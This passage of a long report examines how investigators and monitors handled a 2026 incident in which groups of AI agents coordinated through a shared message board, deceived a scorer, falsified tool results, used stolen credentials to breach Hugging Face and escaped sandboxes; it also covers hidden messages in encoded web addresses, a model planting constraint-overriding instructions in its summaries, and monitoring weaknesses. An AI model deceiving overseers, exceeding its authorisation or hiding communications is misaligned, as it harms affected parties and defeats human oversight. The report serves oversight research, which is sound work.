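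A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, may also contain information that its written answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from these activations. For a small Qwen model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the model's best written answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures from the same dataset, so part of its advantage may come from having learned the usual patterns of mistakes in these logs.

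Researchers can avoid uncertain answers by inserting the errors themselves. According to *SearchAuditor* (2026), the method AgenTracer gets some of its training examples this way. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes in ordinary work, so a method trained on inserted errors may do less well on real failures.

### Why failure attribution is not premise tracing

The result of a failure-attribution test depends on how it defines responsibility. Who&When looks for the earliest decisive mistake, which in the example of the deleted folder would probably be the notes agent's removal of the 30-day limit. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. They would attribute it to the deletion agent if that agent had been responsible for confirming that the folder was unused.

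Both answers help repair the system, but neither shows that the whole group was relying on one look at 30 days of logs. That look was not a mistake, so a method that searches for mistakes is unlikely to report it.

Few tests come closer to tracing a claim. The nearest match is *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which labels 1,351 agent runs with the part that led to a particular behaviour. It traces an action to a part of one run, not a claim through several agents. A comparison in *SearchAuditor* also lists MemTrace, a set of 160 traces for diagnosing failures in agents' memory. The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests whether a method can tell independent sources from copies, which the calculation with five reports requires, but not whether it can reconstruct the route a claim took.

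No published test appears to score methods on tracing a claim in a shared store all the way back to an observation. Tracing the whole route would be harder than finding a single link, because each link adds another chance of error. A method that gets each link right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get an entire four-link route right only about 66% of the time.

Researchers could build a test of tracing methods by planting claims with known origins, as Yu and colleagues did with invented claims and Cognizant with its scripture. Some claims should rest on a real observation, and others should have no basis. Sometimes several agents should make the same discovery independently, to identify methods that mistake every similarity for copying. The method would have to name the origin, each link in the route and the number of independent sources. Scoring these answers separately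 would show whether a method that finds the right origin can also tell independent reports from copies.

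## How far agents' words and AI-written analyses can be trusted

Most of the evidence about the OpenAI board is text that agents wrote, and METR's analysis agents did most of the reading. Najarro and colleagues give the best argument for relying on such text. They observe that systems transparent enough to question are usually too simple to do anything complex. In a cellular automaton, for example, the cells of a grid change by a fixed rule that an observer can look up in a small table. A language model has no such table, but agents communicate with one another in natural language, so an observer can read how a norm took shape and ask an agent why it acted.

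The paper sorts the evidence into six channels. The last column of this table applies them to the research model that ran most of the July agents.

| Channel | What an observer studies | Available to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How the model responds to many different inputs | Recorded runs only, no new tests |
| Attributional | Which parts of the input or the model led to an output | No |
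| Concept-based | Concepts in the model's internal activations | No |
| Mechanistic | The internal circuits that carry out a computation | No |
| Agentic | The agent's reasoning and its answers to questions | Chains of thought, but no questions |
| Stigmergic | Traces that agents leave in their surroundings | Messages and files |

Najarro and colleagues want observers to check what agents write against the other channels, but most of those were unavailable for this model. Questioning the model might also have helped less than one would expect, because a model retains nothing from a finished run. A fresh copy could explain an agent's action only by reading the transcript, as any outsider would.

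According to the paper, researchers use "interpretability" to mean several things, including whether people can read a system, predict its behavior and trace what causes it. Agents' words can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Reading terse messages and reasoning

Even with the transcripts, METR was sometimes unsure what agents meant. It marks the doubtful parts of its paraphrases with angle brackets, and says it could not interpret two phrases in one of the messages it reproduces. The agents' chains of thought are often as terse as their messages. An agent that had agreed to a risky experiment wrote "For our own, no way fix", which presumably means that nothing could save its own task.

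Such wording can leave an agent's intentions unclear. One agent considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch". The "swarm" was probably other agents rushing to use the method. "Service patch" could mean a routine software fix or, as METR suggests, any of several human responses. Only the second reading suggests that the agent wanted to avoid human attention in general. The ambiguity matters because METR lists this among the strongest examples it found of agents trying to avoid detection by people.

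### Whether stated reasons are the real causes

A stated reason is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the action. In the deleted-folder example, the deletion agent's reason would be unfaithful if it wrote that it deleted the folder because two entries in the notes listed it as unused, but it would have deleted the folder whatever the notes contained.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. With the explanations, the predictions were right 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more often, depending on the model. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. Tests with reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, but even for the best models about two thirds of the errors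 remained.

An explanation that usually helps can still mislead in a particular case. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what models wrote when they were supposed to follow a source document. In 65.1% of its traces, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from the source without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of its traces. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

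An auditor might notice that GPT-4o gave no reason. The problem in the Claude traces is harder to notice because they look responsible, and a reader who has not seen the original instructions cannot tell that the model replaced its task with another.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. But a single model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. So if an auditor reruns an agent once and gets a different explanation, this does not show that the first one was false.

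Models can also do more than they used to without writing down their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) gave models more than 30,000 questions without letting them reason in writing, and estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was just over three minutes, and the figure has doubled about every year for six years. An attack lasting days would still require a great deal of written reasoning. But a person can decide whether to trust a colleague's message in three minutes, so an agent could make that kind of decision without leaving its real reasons in the transcript.

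Chains of thought have become harder to monitor since July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports this and similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it still described the reasoning as legible and informative. These disclosures rest mainly on the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. An auditor of a similar incident today might learn less from the chains of thought than METR did.

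The July agents seem to have been candid in their reasoning. They wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." METR is not sure why the agents did not expect the scorer to read their thoughts. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. Agents that expected no reader had little incentive to make their reasoning look good, so deliberate deception in the chains of thought is less likely. But an agent can be candid and still be wrong about what caused its action.

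### When public and private statements differ

Outsiders studying a public forum see only what agents say to one another. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this can differ from what the same agents say in confidence.

Two agents running on the same model spent five rounds discussing whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a research manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. At each turn, an agent gave a public statement to its partner and another statement that it believed was confidential. Only the public statement entered the conversation. The agents had no instruction to agree, but in some runs one had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a coming evaluation.

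The researchers ran 750 discussions with ten models. Without an added reason to agree, that agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of cases. With one, they differed in 39.9%. Adding context that supported the agent's own role had no such effect (0.5%), so extra text alone does not explain the increase. The models varied greatly:

| Model | No added context | Past reason to agree | Future reason to agree |
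|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Each percentage comes from about 75 answers in only 15 discussions, so small differences between models mean little, though large ones are hard to dismiss.

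In the promotion case, an agent said in confidence that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence" but still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answers as the agents' true beliefs. This caution is sensible because a model told to speak off the record may write what a person in that role would be expected to say privately.

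The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents kept asserting a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call that the group could not see.

Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%. In groups with three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The table shows what agents had said in the chat when their private answer was false.

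| Public response to the false claim | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 36.6% |
| Endorsed it | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% |
| Said something unrelated | 0.5% |

In one discussion, attackers claimed that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies rather than Amsterdam. An agent called Grace privately answered Orchies before and after a round. In the chat, it noted how many agents had come across Amsterdam and asked if there was a reason for the discrepancy. Anyone reading only the chat would probably have thought Grace doubted the attackers' claim.

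An agent's private answer may not reflect what it believes either. The researchers asked agents to answer based on their knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have reported what the others were claiming. To test this, the researchers asked agents for their own views, and the false answers persisted.

Agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. An agent's silence is therefore a poor sign of what it will say or do later. An auditor who counts public endorsements may overestimate agreement when agents have a reason to please one another, and underestimate it when agents accept a false claim without saying so. On the OpenAI board, investigators could at least compare each agent's posts with its reasoning, which is how they learned that KAM1196A was reluctant to keep its promise.

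Tool results are normally safer evidence than an agent's own words, but about 7% of the July transcripts contained falsified tool results. The only falsifications METR found were small tests that were obvious to a reader. METR could not rule out more ambitious falsification, which might leave no visible trace, but it would have expected to find some intermediate cases if that had happened. To check a doubtful result, an auditor needs a record that the agents could not alter, such as the log of the server they contacted.

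### Mistakes by METR's analysis agents

METR's analysis agents often directed teams of further agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but the reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Several errors went unnoticed for some time or came to light only through later work:

- One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart.
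- Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that failed on inspection, although it also found real conflicts between agents.
- An early sweep for deception did not pick up the falsified tool results.

GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which was a harder problem to detect. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

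METR then asked a second analysis agent to review the episode. It said the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent in the episode had the board's approval and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. But the board consisted of other agents taking part in the attack, and they had no authority over Hugging Face's code. The reviewer had accepted the group's own view of who could give permission. Some agents on the board had made the same mistake when they treated the absence of a HOLD as permission to use someone else's credentials.

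METR also warns that its analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was, which would weaken claims about the group's organisation. If they also read the transcripts too charitably, the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker too. In one transcript, for example, an agent looked for a method that would be "less suspicious", and an analysis agent argued that this referred to an automated filter and not to a person. The analysis agent may have been right, but a charitable reader would probably prefer that interpretation anyway.

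GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR worried that reading about agents helping one another could make the analysis agents more inclined to do the same. METR noticed no specific lie but was not confident it would have caught one, so it could not rule out deception.

METR responds to these concerns that a manual investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. If each of the 1,300 transcripts took 100 hours to read, reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work for one person. METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Given the time limit, using AI readers was justified, but METR still had to decide which of the AI's findings to check by hand.

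### How to check an AI reader

Some findings are easy to check. If an analysis agent names the tool call that wrote a message, a person can open the transcript and look. An agent's motive is much harder to verify, and so is a claim that something never happened in 1,300 transcripts.

In the failure-attribution tests, the best models usually agreed with human experts about which agent caused a failure in a long log, but not about the exact step. These tests do not measure how well a model judges deception or motive.

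An auditor can correct a count by checking a sample of what the AI reader flagged and a sample of what it did not. Let f be the share of passages that it flagged, a the share of flagged passages that really show the behaviour, and b the share of unflagged passages that do. Then:

true share ≈ f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose an AI reader flags 300 of 1,000 passages as deceptive. A person checks 50 of the flagged passages and agrees with 45, then checks 100 of the unflagged passages and finds two that are deceptive. The estimated share of deceptive passages is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284, or 284 passages. The number missed is proportionally the least certain part of this estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for two in 100 runs from about 0.5% to 7%, so the AI could have missed from four to 49 of the 700 unflagged passages.

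Huang, Zou and colleagues made a correction of this kind by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 200 of the private answers that a DeepSeek model had labelled. The two models' weighted agreement was 87.5%. Adjusting for the disagreements lowered the share of agents that ended with the false answer from 60.5% to 57.8%, so the main result did not depend on which model labelled the answers. But two models can make the same mistake, so a person should check at least some of the passages on which they agree.

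An AI reader's analysis also depends on the information it is given. A reader given the task's original instructions can detect when an agent replaced the task with another. The reader in the Hugging Face case might have done better if told clearly who could authorise changes to the code. METR does not report testing this, but it did get somewhat better results by changing its prompts. Using a model that took no part in the incident would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the tendency to adopt an agent's viewpoint.

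### A founding scene and a leading character

After the AI readers summarize the transcripts, people still have to turn the summaries into an account that others can follow. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that this step changes how the incident looks by turning many small acts by different agents into a story about one collective, with a beginning and a leading character.

Grinbaum thinks the collective was more than something people imagined. Agents built up conventions and assignments through their messages, and later agents found these already in place and cited them as reasons to act. He calls this loop "self-transcendence" and the resulting order "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board that stored the text. He does not claim the Board is conscious or morally responsible.

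The title refers to an ancient Jewish text, the *Book of the Watchers*, in which two hundred angels plan to descend to earth and take human wives. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. The oath turns a loose plan into a joint undertaking in a single scene. Grinbaum's "Hermon moment" is the point at which people retell a gradual process as though it had begun with such a scene. Rousseau's social contract similarly describes a political community as the product of one agreement that need never have happened.

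The records contain no such agreement. Even the founder's first message, the most obvious candidate for a founding moment, was only a request for help, and another board already existed. News reports quickly described the agents as a collective. Grinbaum quotes Reuters calling them a "swarm" and Gizmodo calling them a "hierarchical quasi-government". METR's report also condenses the evidence. Its opening diagram follows an agent from discovering the board to joining the attack, but its three quotations come from three different agents.

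The evidence on coordinators supports Grinbaum's warning against looking for a single leader. METR estimates that the founder's successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, which is a large share for one agent but leaves about 90% to others. The attack on Hugging Face also involved many agents. The founder first suggested looking for the credentials that 38148c later found, and an agent called MARB051 set up a place on the board to organise the work before JAN183411 and LILY became coordinators. An account centred on the successor would leave out most of this activity.

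The evidence that the Board had authority over its members is more mixed. Some habits outlasted the agents that started them. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. But agents also ignored HOLDs, and at least one refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Grinbaum relies on chains of thought such as "We should obey collective", but accepts that the reasons agents state may not be the real causes of their actions.

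The choice of examples may also have influenced Grinbaum's account. He notes that AI readers selected many of them and may have judged misconduct too leniently, but he sees no obvious bias towards describing the agents as human-like. METR's warning about exaggerated coordination makes this less reassuring, because a reader that overestimates teamwork would tend to pick passages where the group looks most like an organisation.

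Grinbaum's most practical concern is that blaming the Board may reduce scrutiny of the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Their decisions began before the founder's first message. On July 4, agents used the store so heavily that it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on July 7. A history that starts with a request for help on the evening of July 8 would omit these decisions.

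## Monitoring groups of agents while they run

A monitor, unlike an investigator, has to raise the alarm while someone can still stop the agents. OpenAI's staff had several chances to do so in 2026. In late May, six weeks before the July board began, they saw an agent using a message board, and security tools raised alerts in June and July. How much a monitor can detect depends on whether it watches single actions, one agent's transcript, the traffic in shared stores or the behaviour of the whole group.

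### Four levels of monitoring

| Level | Signal | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | A dangerous or forbidden step, such as a scan of the network | Low for fixed rules, higher if a model reviews each action | What a permitted action, such as writing a note, means to other agents |
| One agent's transcript and reasoning | The agent's plan, its doubts and its reasons for trusting a message | A model has to read everything the agent writes | Whether the claims it took from other agents are true |
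| Traffic in shared stores | New message formats, replies, sudden growth | Logging is cheap, but interpreting terse messages is not | Why agents wrote a message, and whether readers acted on it |
| Statistics of the whole group | Changes in contacts, timing or wording | Records from every agent, and a baseline for normal behaviour | What the agents have come to believe |

The deletion of "records-2019" could have passed at all four levels. The deletion agent was doing its assigned job and looked for confirmation first, and a few notes among four agents are ordinary traffic. To catch the error, a monitor would have had to go back to the survey agent's original note or check the claim outside the group.

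Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model individually reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it is made, and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it was tried on. But it might well have let the first messages through, because in May the agents wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability.

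Monitors that read the chain of thought can catch intentions that actions alone do not reveal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often state plainly that they plan to cheat, and that a second model can flag these statements. When the researchers penalised models for these thoughts, the models mostly went on misbehaving but hid their intent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. METR tested this by giving agents a second task alongside their main one and having another model watch for it.

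A monitor of this kind could have noticed the July agents drifting from their assignments, since one of them wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." It would have had more trouble recognizing when an agent acted on permission that another agent had no authority to give. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, writing "GO authorization arrived!" Its transcript contains an objection followed by what looks like permission, so the monitor has to know who sent the GO to see that the permission was worthless. METR's analysis agents had trouble with this kind of judgment.

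To monitor shared stores, an operator first has to know what counts as one. In training, OpenAI's agents hid messages in web addresses that ended up on a page other agents could read. OpenAI gives a made-up example of the technique:

`agent-07%3A%20answer%28Q12%29%3D42%3B%20need%20answer%28Q19%29%3D%3F`

In a web address, `%3A` stands for a colon, `%20` for a space and `%3D` for an equals sign. Decoded, the text reads "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?", so the agent is offering one test answer and asking for another. A monitor that covered only files and chat channels would miss this message. Monitoring has to cover any place where one agent can leave a trace that another can read, including file names, logs and error pages.

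Statistics for the whole group can reveal a trend that no single transcript shows, but only if they measure the right thing. OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the research model and counted unauthorised communication. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a simple count of messages would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share. Researchers have also proposed an information-theoretic measure of how closely agents' actions depend on one another, which does not require reading the messages.

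### What OpenAI noticed before and after the attack

The first message OpenAI has found dates from May 12, when an agent in training asked whether others had a missing file. The table combines OpenAI's two August accounts of what its staff noticed after that.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board through June |
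| June 27 | A security tool reported a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The store failed under heavy use, and an alert followed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, then closed that route and rebuilt the store |
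| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual requests involving the store's credentials | Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |

The June entry is the most telling because the responders found the board itself. OpenAI had a signal then, but the people on call judged that the run could continue. On July 5, responders dealt with a break-in by repairing the credentials and the vulnerable software. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or see why the messages mattered. Soon after the tests resumed, agents were sending messages again, now in folder names instead of files.

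None of these alerts came from a monitor that was looking for coordination. A single badly behaved program could cause a network scan, an overloaded server or odd credential requests, so each alert pointed responders towards a technical fault or an intrusion. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but was not running them on these evaluations.

The July 19 alert came six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. While OpenAI investigated, other agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. It linked the agents to the break-in on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those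 credentials after the attack.

### The changes OpenAI announced and made

OpenAI announced changes to its monitoring on August 26, and OpenAI described the resulting system on October 29.

| Announced in August | Reported by the end of October |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | Every training run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
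| Alerts that page staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In a September case, an alert within 15 minutes and a person reviewing it three minutes later |
| Clearer rules on what staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | A framework, published in September, for flagging and investigating incidents |
| Eventually, automatic shutdown for severe cases | Alerts go to people, who decide what to do |

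Most of the programme was therefore in place within about two months. The first row leaves open how much of the work on GPT-5.6 Sol is monitored. Sol is less capable than Astra, so it seems to belong to the group for which OpenAI reports monitoring most work, but the August rule was supposed to cover all its training and evaluations with tools. METR estimated that in July OpenAI's system could monitor 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

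The new system has four stages, which become more thorough and more expensive:

1. **Activation probes**, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activations. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, so they raise many false alarms. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.
2. **A reviewer model**, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
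3. **An investigating agent**, which can read the agent's whole history and run code to test what happened.
4. **An automated investigation**, used for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The second check is well timed because claims lose their caveats in summaries, and new instructions can also be introduced there. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists a case in which an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own summaries, including some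 to disregard its normal constraints.

The random 5% check is a weak safeguard against a single agent but a much better one against a group. Suppose the probes miss a message board completely and the random check has a 5% chance of picking out each agent's activity. It would miss a lone agent 95% of the time. The July board had 53 users within three hours, so the chance of picking out at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁵³, or 93%. The reviewer would still have to recognise that the messages mattered.

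All four stages, as reported, start from the activity of one agent. The reviewer is deliberately given the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps it judge whether the agent behaved reasonably, but it also means the reviewer reads the same false premise with the same apparent support. A reviewer given the deletion agent's context would find two entries that agree. The later stages could do better if they opened other agents' transcripts, but they run only if the reviewer flags something.

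### How well the new monitors performed

OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to stop the attack. But the company ran the simulation itself, and for its August review it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the replayed monitors had the same advantage, the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

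The alert would also have come late for anyone interested in how the group formed. If the margin was close to 30 hours, the alert would have arrived between late on July 9 and mid-morning on July 10, depending on which step counts as the breach. By then the board was at least a day old, the founder's successor was handing out assignments, and many agents were already trying to deceive a scorer that did not check their work. The monitors reacted to the escape and not to the messages, at least in the published account.

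The September case is better evidence because it was new. During a training run, a model found that it could reach the internet through DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But this was again an escape from a sandbox, which crosses a clear boundary, and an agent that adopts a false belief from its peers does not cross one.

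### Detecting coordination directly

A detector can monitor the group as a whole using data on who reads and answers whom, when agents act, and which words they share.

The first is the most reliable if agents are not supposed to be in contact at all. OpenAI meant the ExploitGym agents to work alone, so a single reply from one to another would have been enough to raise an alarm, even if nobody understood it. Where agents are supposed to collaborate, contact is normal, and a detector has to look for something subtler, such as many agents suddenly taking direction from one that has no assigned authority.

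Agents that act at the same moment may be following a shared plan, or the same event may have affected all of them. The resets on the OpenAI board interrupted many agents at once, and a detector based only on timing could have flagged this as a coordinated pause. Agents can also use the same wording without coordinating. A rule that raises an alarm when more than half of a group uses the same unusual name would have gone off in Anthropic's test, where 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same branch name. The operator could reduce such errors by running copies of the agents without access to the shared store and checking which words they still choose. Wording that appears only among agents with access is much stronger evidence of a convention.

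However, a convention can use ordinary words. Agents had given "confirmed" and "owner" meanings that mattered, but neither word would stand out in a list of rare terms.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A company runs 10,000 groups of agents a week, and ten of them coordinate in a way that it has forbidden. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Let p be the share of groups that really coordinate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

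pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 0.1% of groups are harmful (p = 0.001), and that a detector flags 90% of harmful groups (d = 0.9) and 2% of harmless ones (f = 0.02). Then about 4.3% of the groups it flags are harmful. Among 10,000 groups, it would flag nine of the ten harmful ones and about 200 harmless ones.

| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
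|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If a person takes half an hour to check each alarm, the 209 alarms in the first row take about 105 hours, or the working week of almost three people. Staff who find nothing in 95 out of 100 cases may also start to dismiss the rest.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false alarms. About eight real cases and ten false alarms remain, so 45% of the alarms are real. But if the second check reads the same text and tends to be misled in the same way, it might keep half the false alarms. Then only 7.5% of the alarms are real, a small gain for the money spent. This is a good reason to compare transcripts with network logs, as OpenAI's fourth stage does, instead of asking another model to read the same transcript.

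The false-alarm rate also has to be stated for a fixed period, because a rate that is low for one check can be unworkably high over a run of several days. OpenAI is working towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, which would mean 336 checks in a week-long run. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999³³⁶, or 29%.

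### Incident logs and independent investigations

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report on agents used inside four companies. METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigations or at least review them. Investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, after a narrower one establishes the basic facts.

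What happened in the months before the attack is a good reason to keep the logs. If the research and security teams had shared a log, the July 5 responders would have had two earlier reports, from late May and June 27, of agents sending messages through the same store. Neither report looked urgent alone, but together with an administrator-level break-in, they might have prompted someone to ask what the agents were telling one another.

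OpenAI has since adopted something close to the logging half of the proposal. Under its September framework, employees can flag possible incidents, safety teams investigate them, and the company decides which to publish. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that complex cases involving third parties go to a "Large Investigation" track, which OpenAI says it would have used for the Hugging Face attack. One of the first six reports covers agents that exchanged requests through an internal software repository while looking for missing files. OpenAI cautions that the reports are individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so an auditor can't use them to estimate p in the calculation above.

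Independent investigation has advanced more slowly. METR is also examining incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that all this is voluntary. Anthropic's first such evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

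The companies also decide what outsiders may ask. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation in the July case largely to a single week. METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), lists OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies as out of scope. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but it did not examine why on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing that question itself.

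Government guidance has begun to define common terms. On October 16, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that companies and countries should also exchange records of near misses. Its example is a British test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and the project's maintainer refused. Each record would include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident, and its effects. For a group of agents, the record would also need to include how they communicated, which of them acted, and where the claim they acted on came from.

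## Experiments in changing how a group coordinates

Once a monitor has found a group acting on a false premise, the operator has to decide what to change. The deleted-folder example shows four options:

| What the operator changes | In the example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the deletion agent to check the schedule of yearly jobs |
| Membership | Add an agent that checks claims independently |
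| The shared store | Keep old versions of the notes, or give each agent its own file |
| Claims and rules in the store | Post a correction, or require a link to evidence beside "confirmed" |

Adding an agent works better than silencing one. In the naming game, a single committed agent could overturn the convention of a group of 48, but in Yu and colleagues' study, silencing the agent that had planted false claims had almost no effect.

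### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether changing agents' instructions changes how they coordinate. In the main experiments, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses, exchange messages or find out how many others are playing.

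Suppose the target is 173. If all ten agents follow the same strategy, they make the same guess and the total is always a multiple of ten. They end up alternating between 170 (ten guesses of 17) and 180 (ten guesses of 18). To reach 173, three agents have to guess 18 while seven guess 17, even though all ten have received the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, since superseded by newer models, under each of three prompts:

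- **Control:** The prompt gives the rules and advises agents to guess the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona:** The prompt adds a character for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Think about others:** The prompt keeps the persona and also asks the agent to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

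### What synergy means

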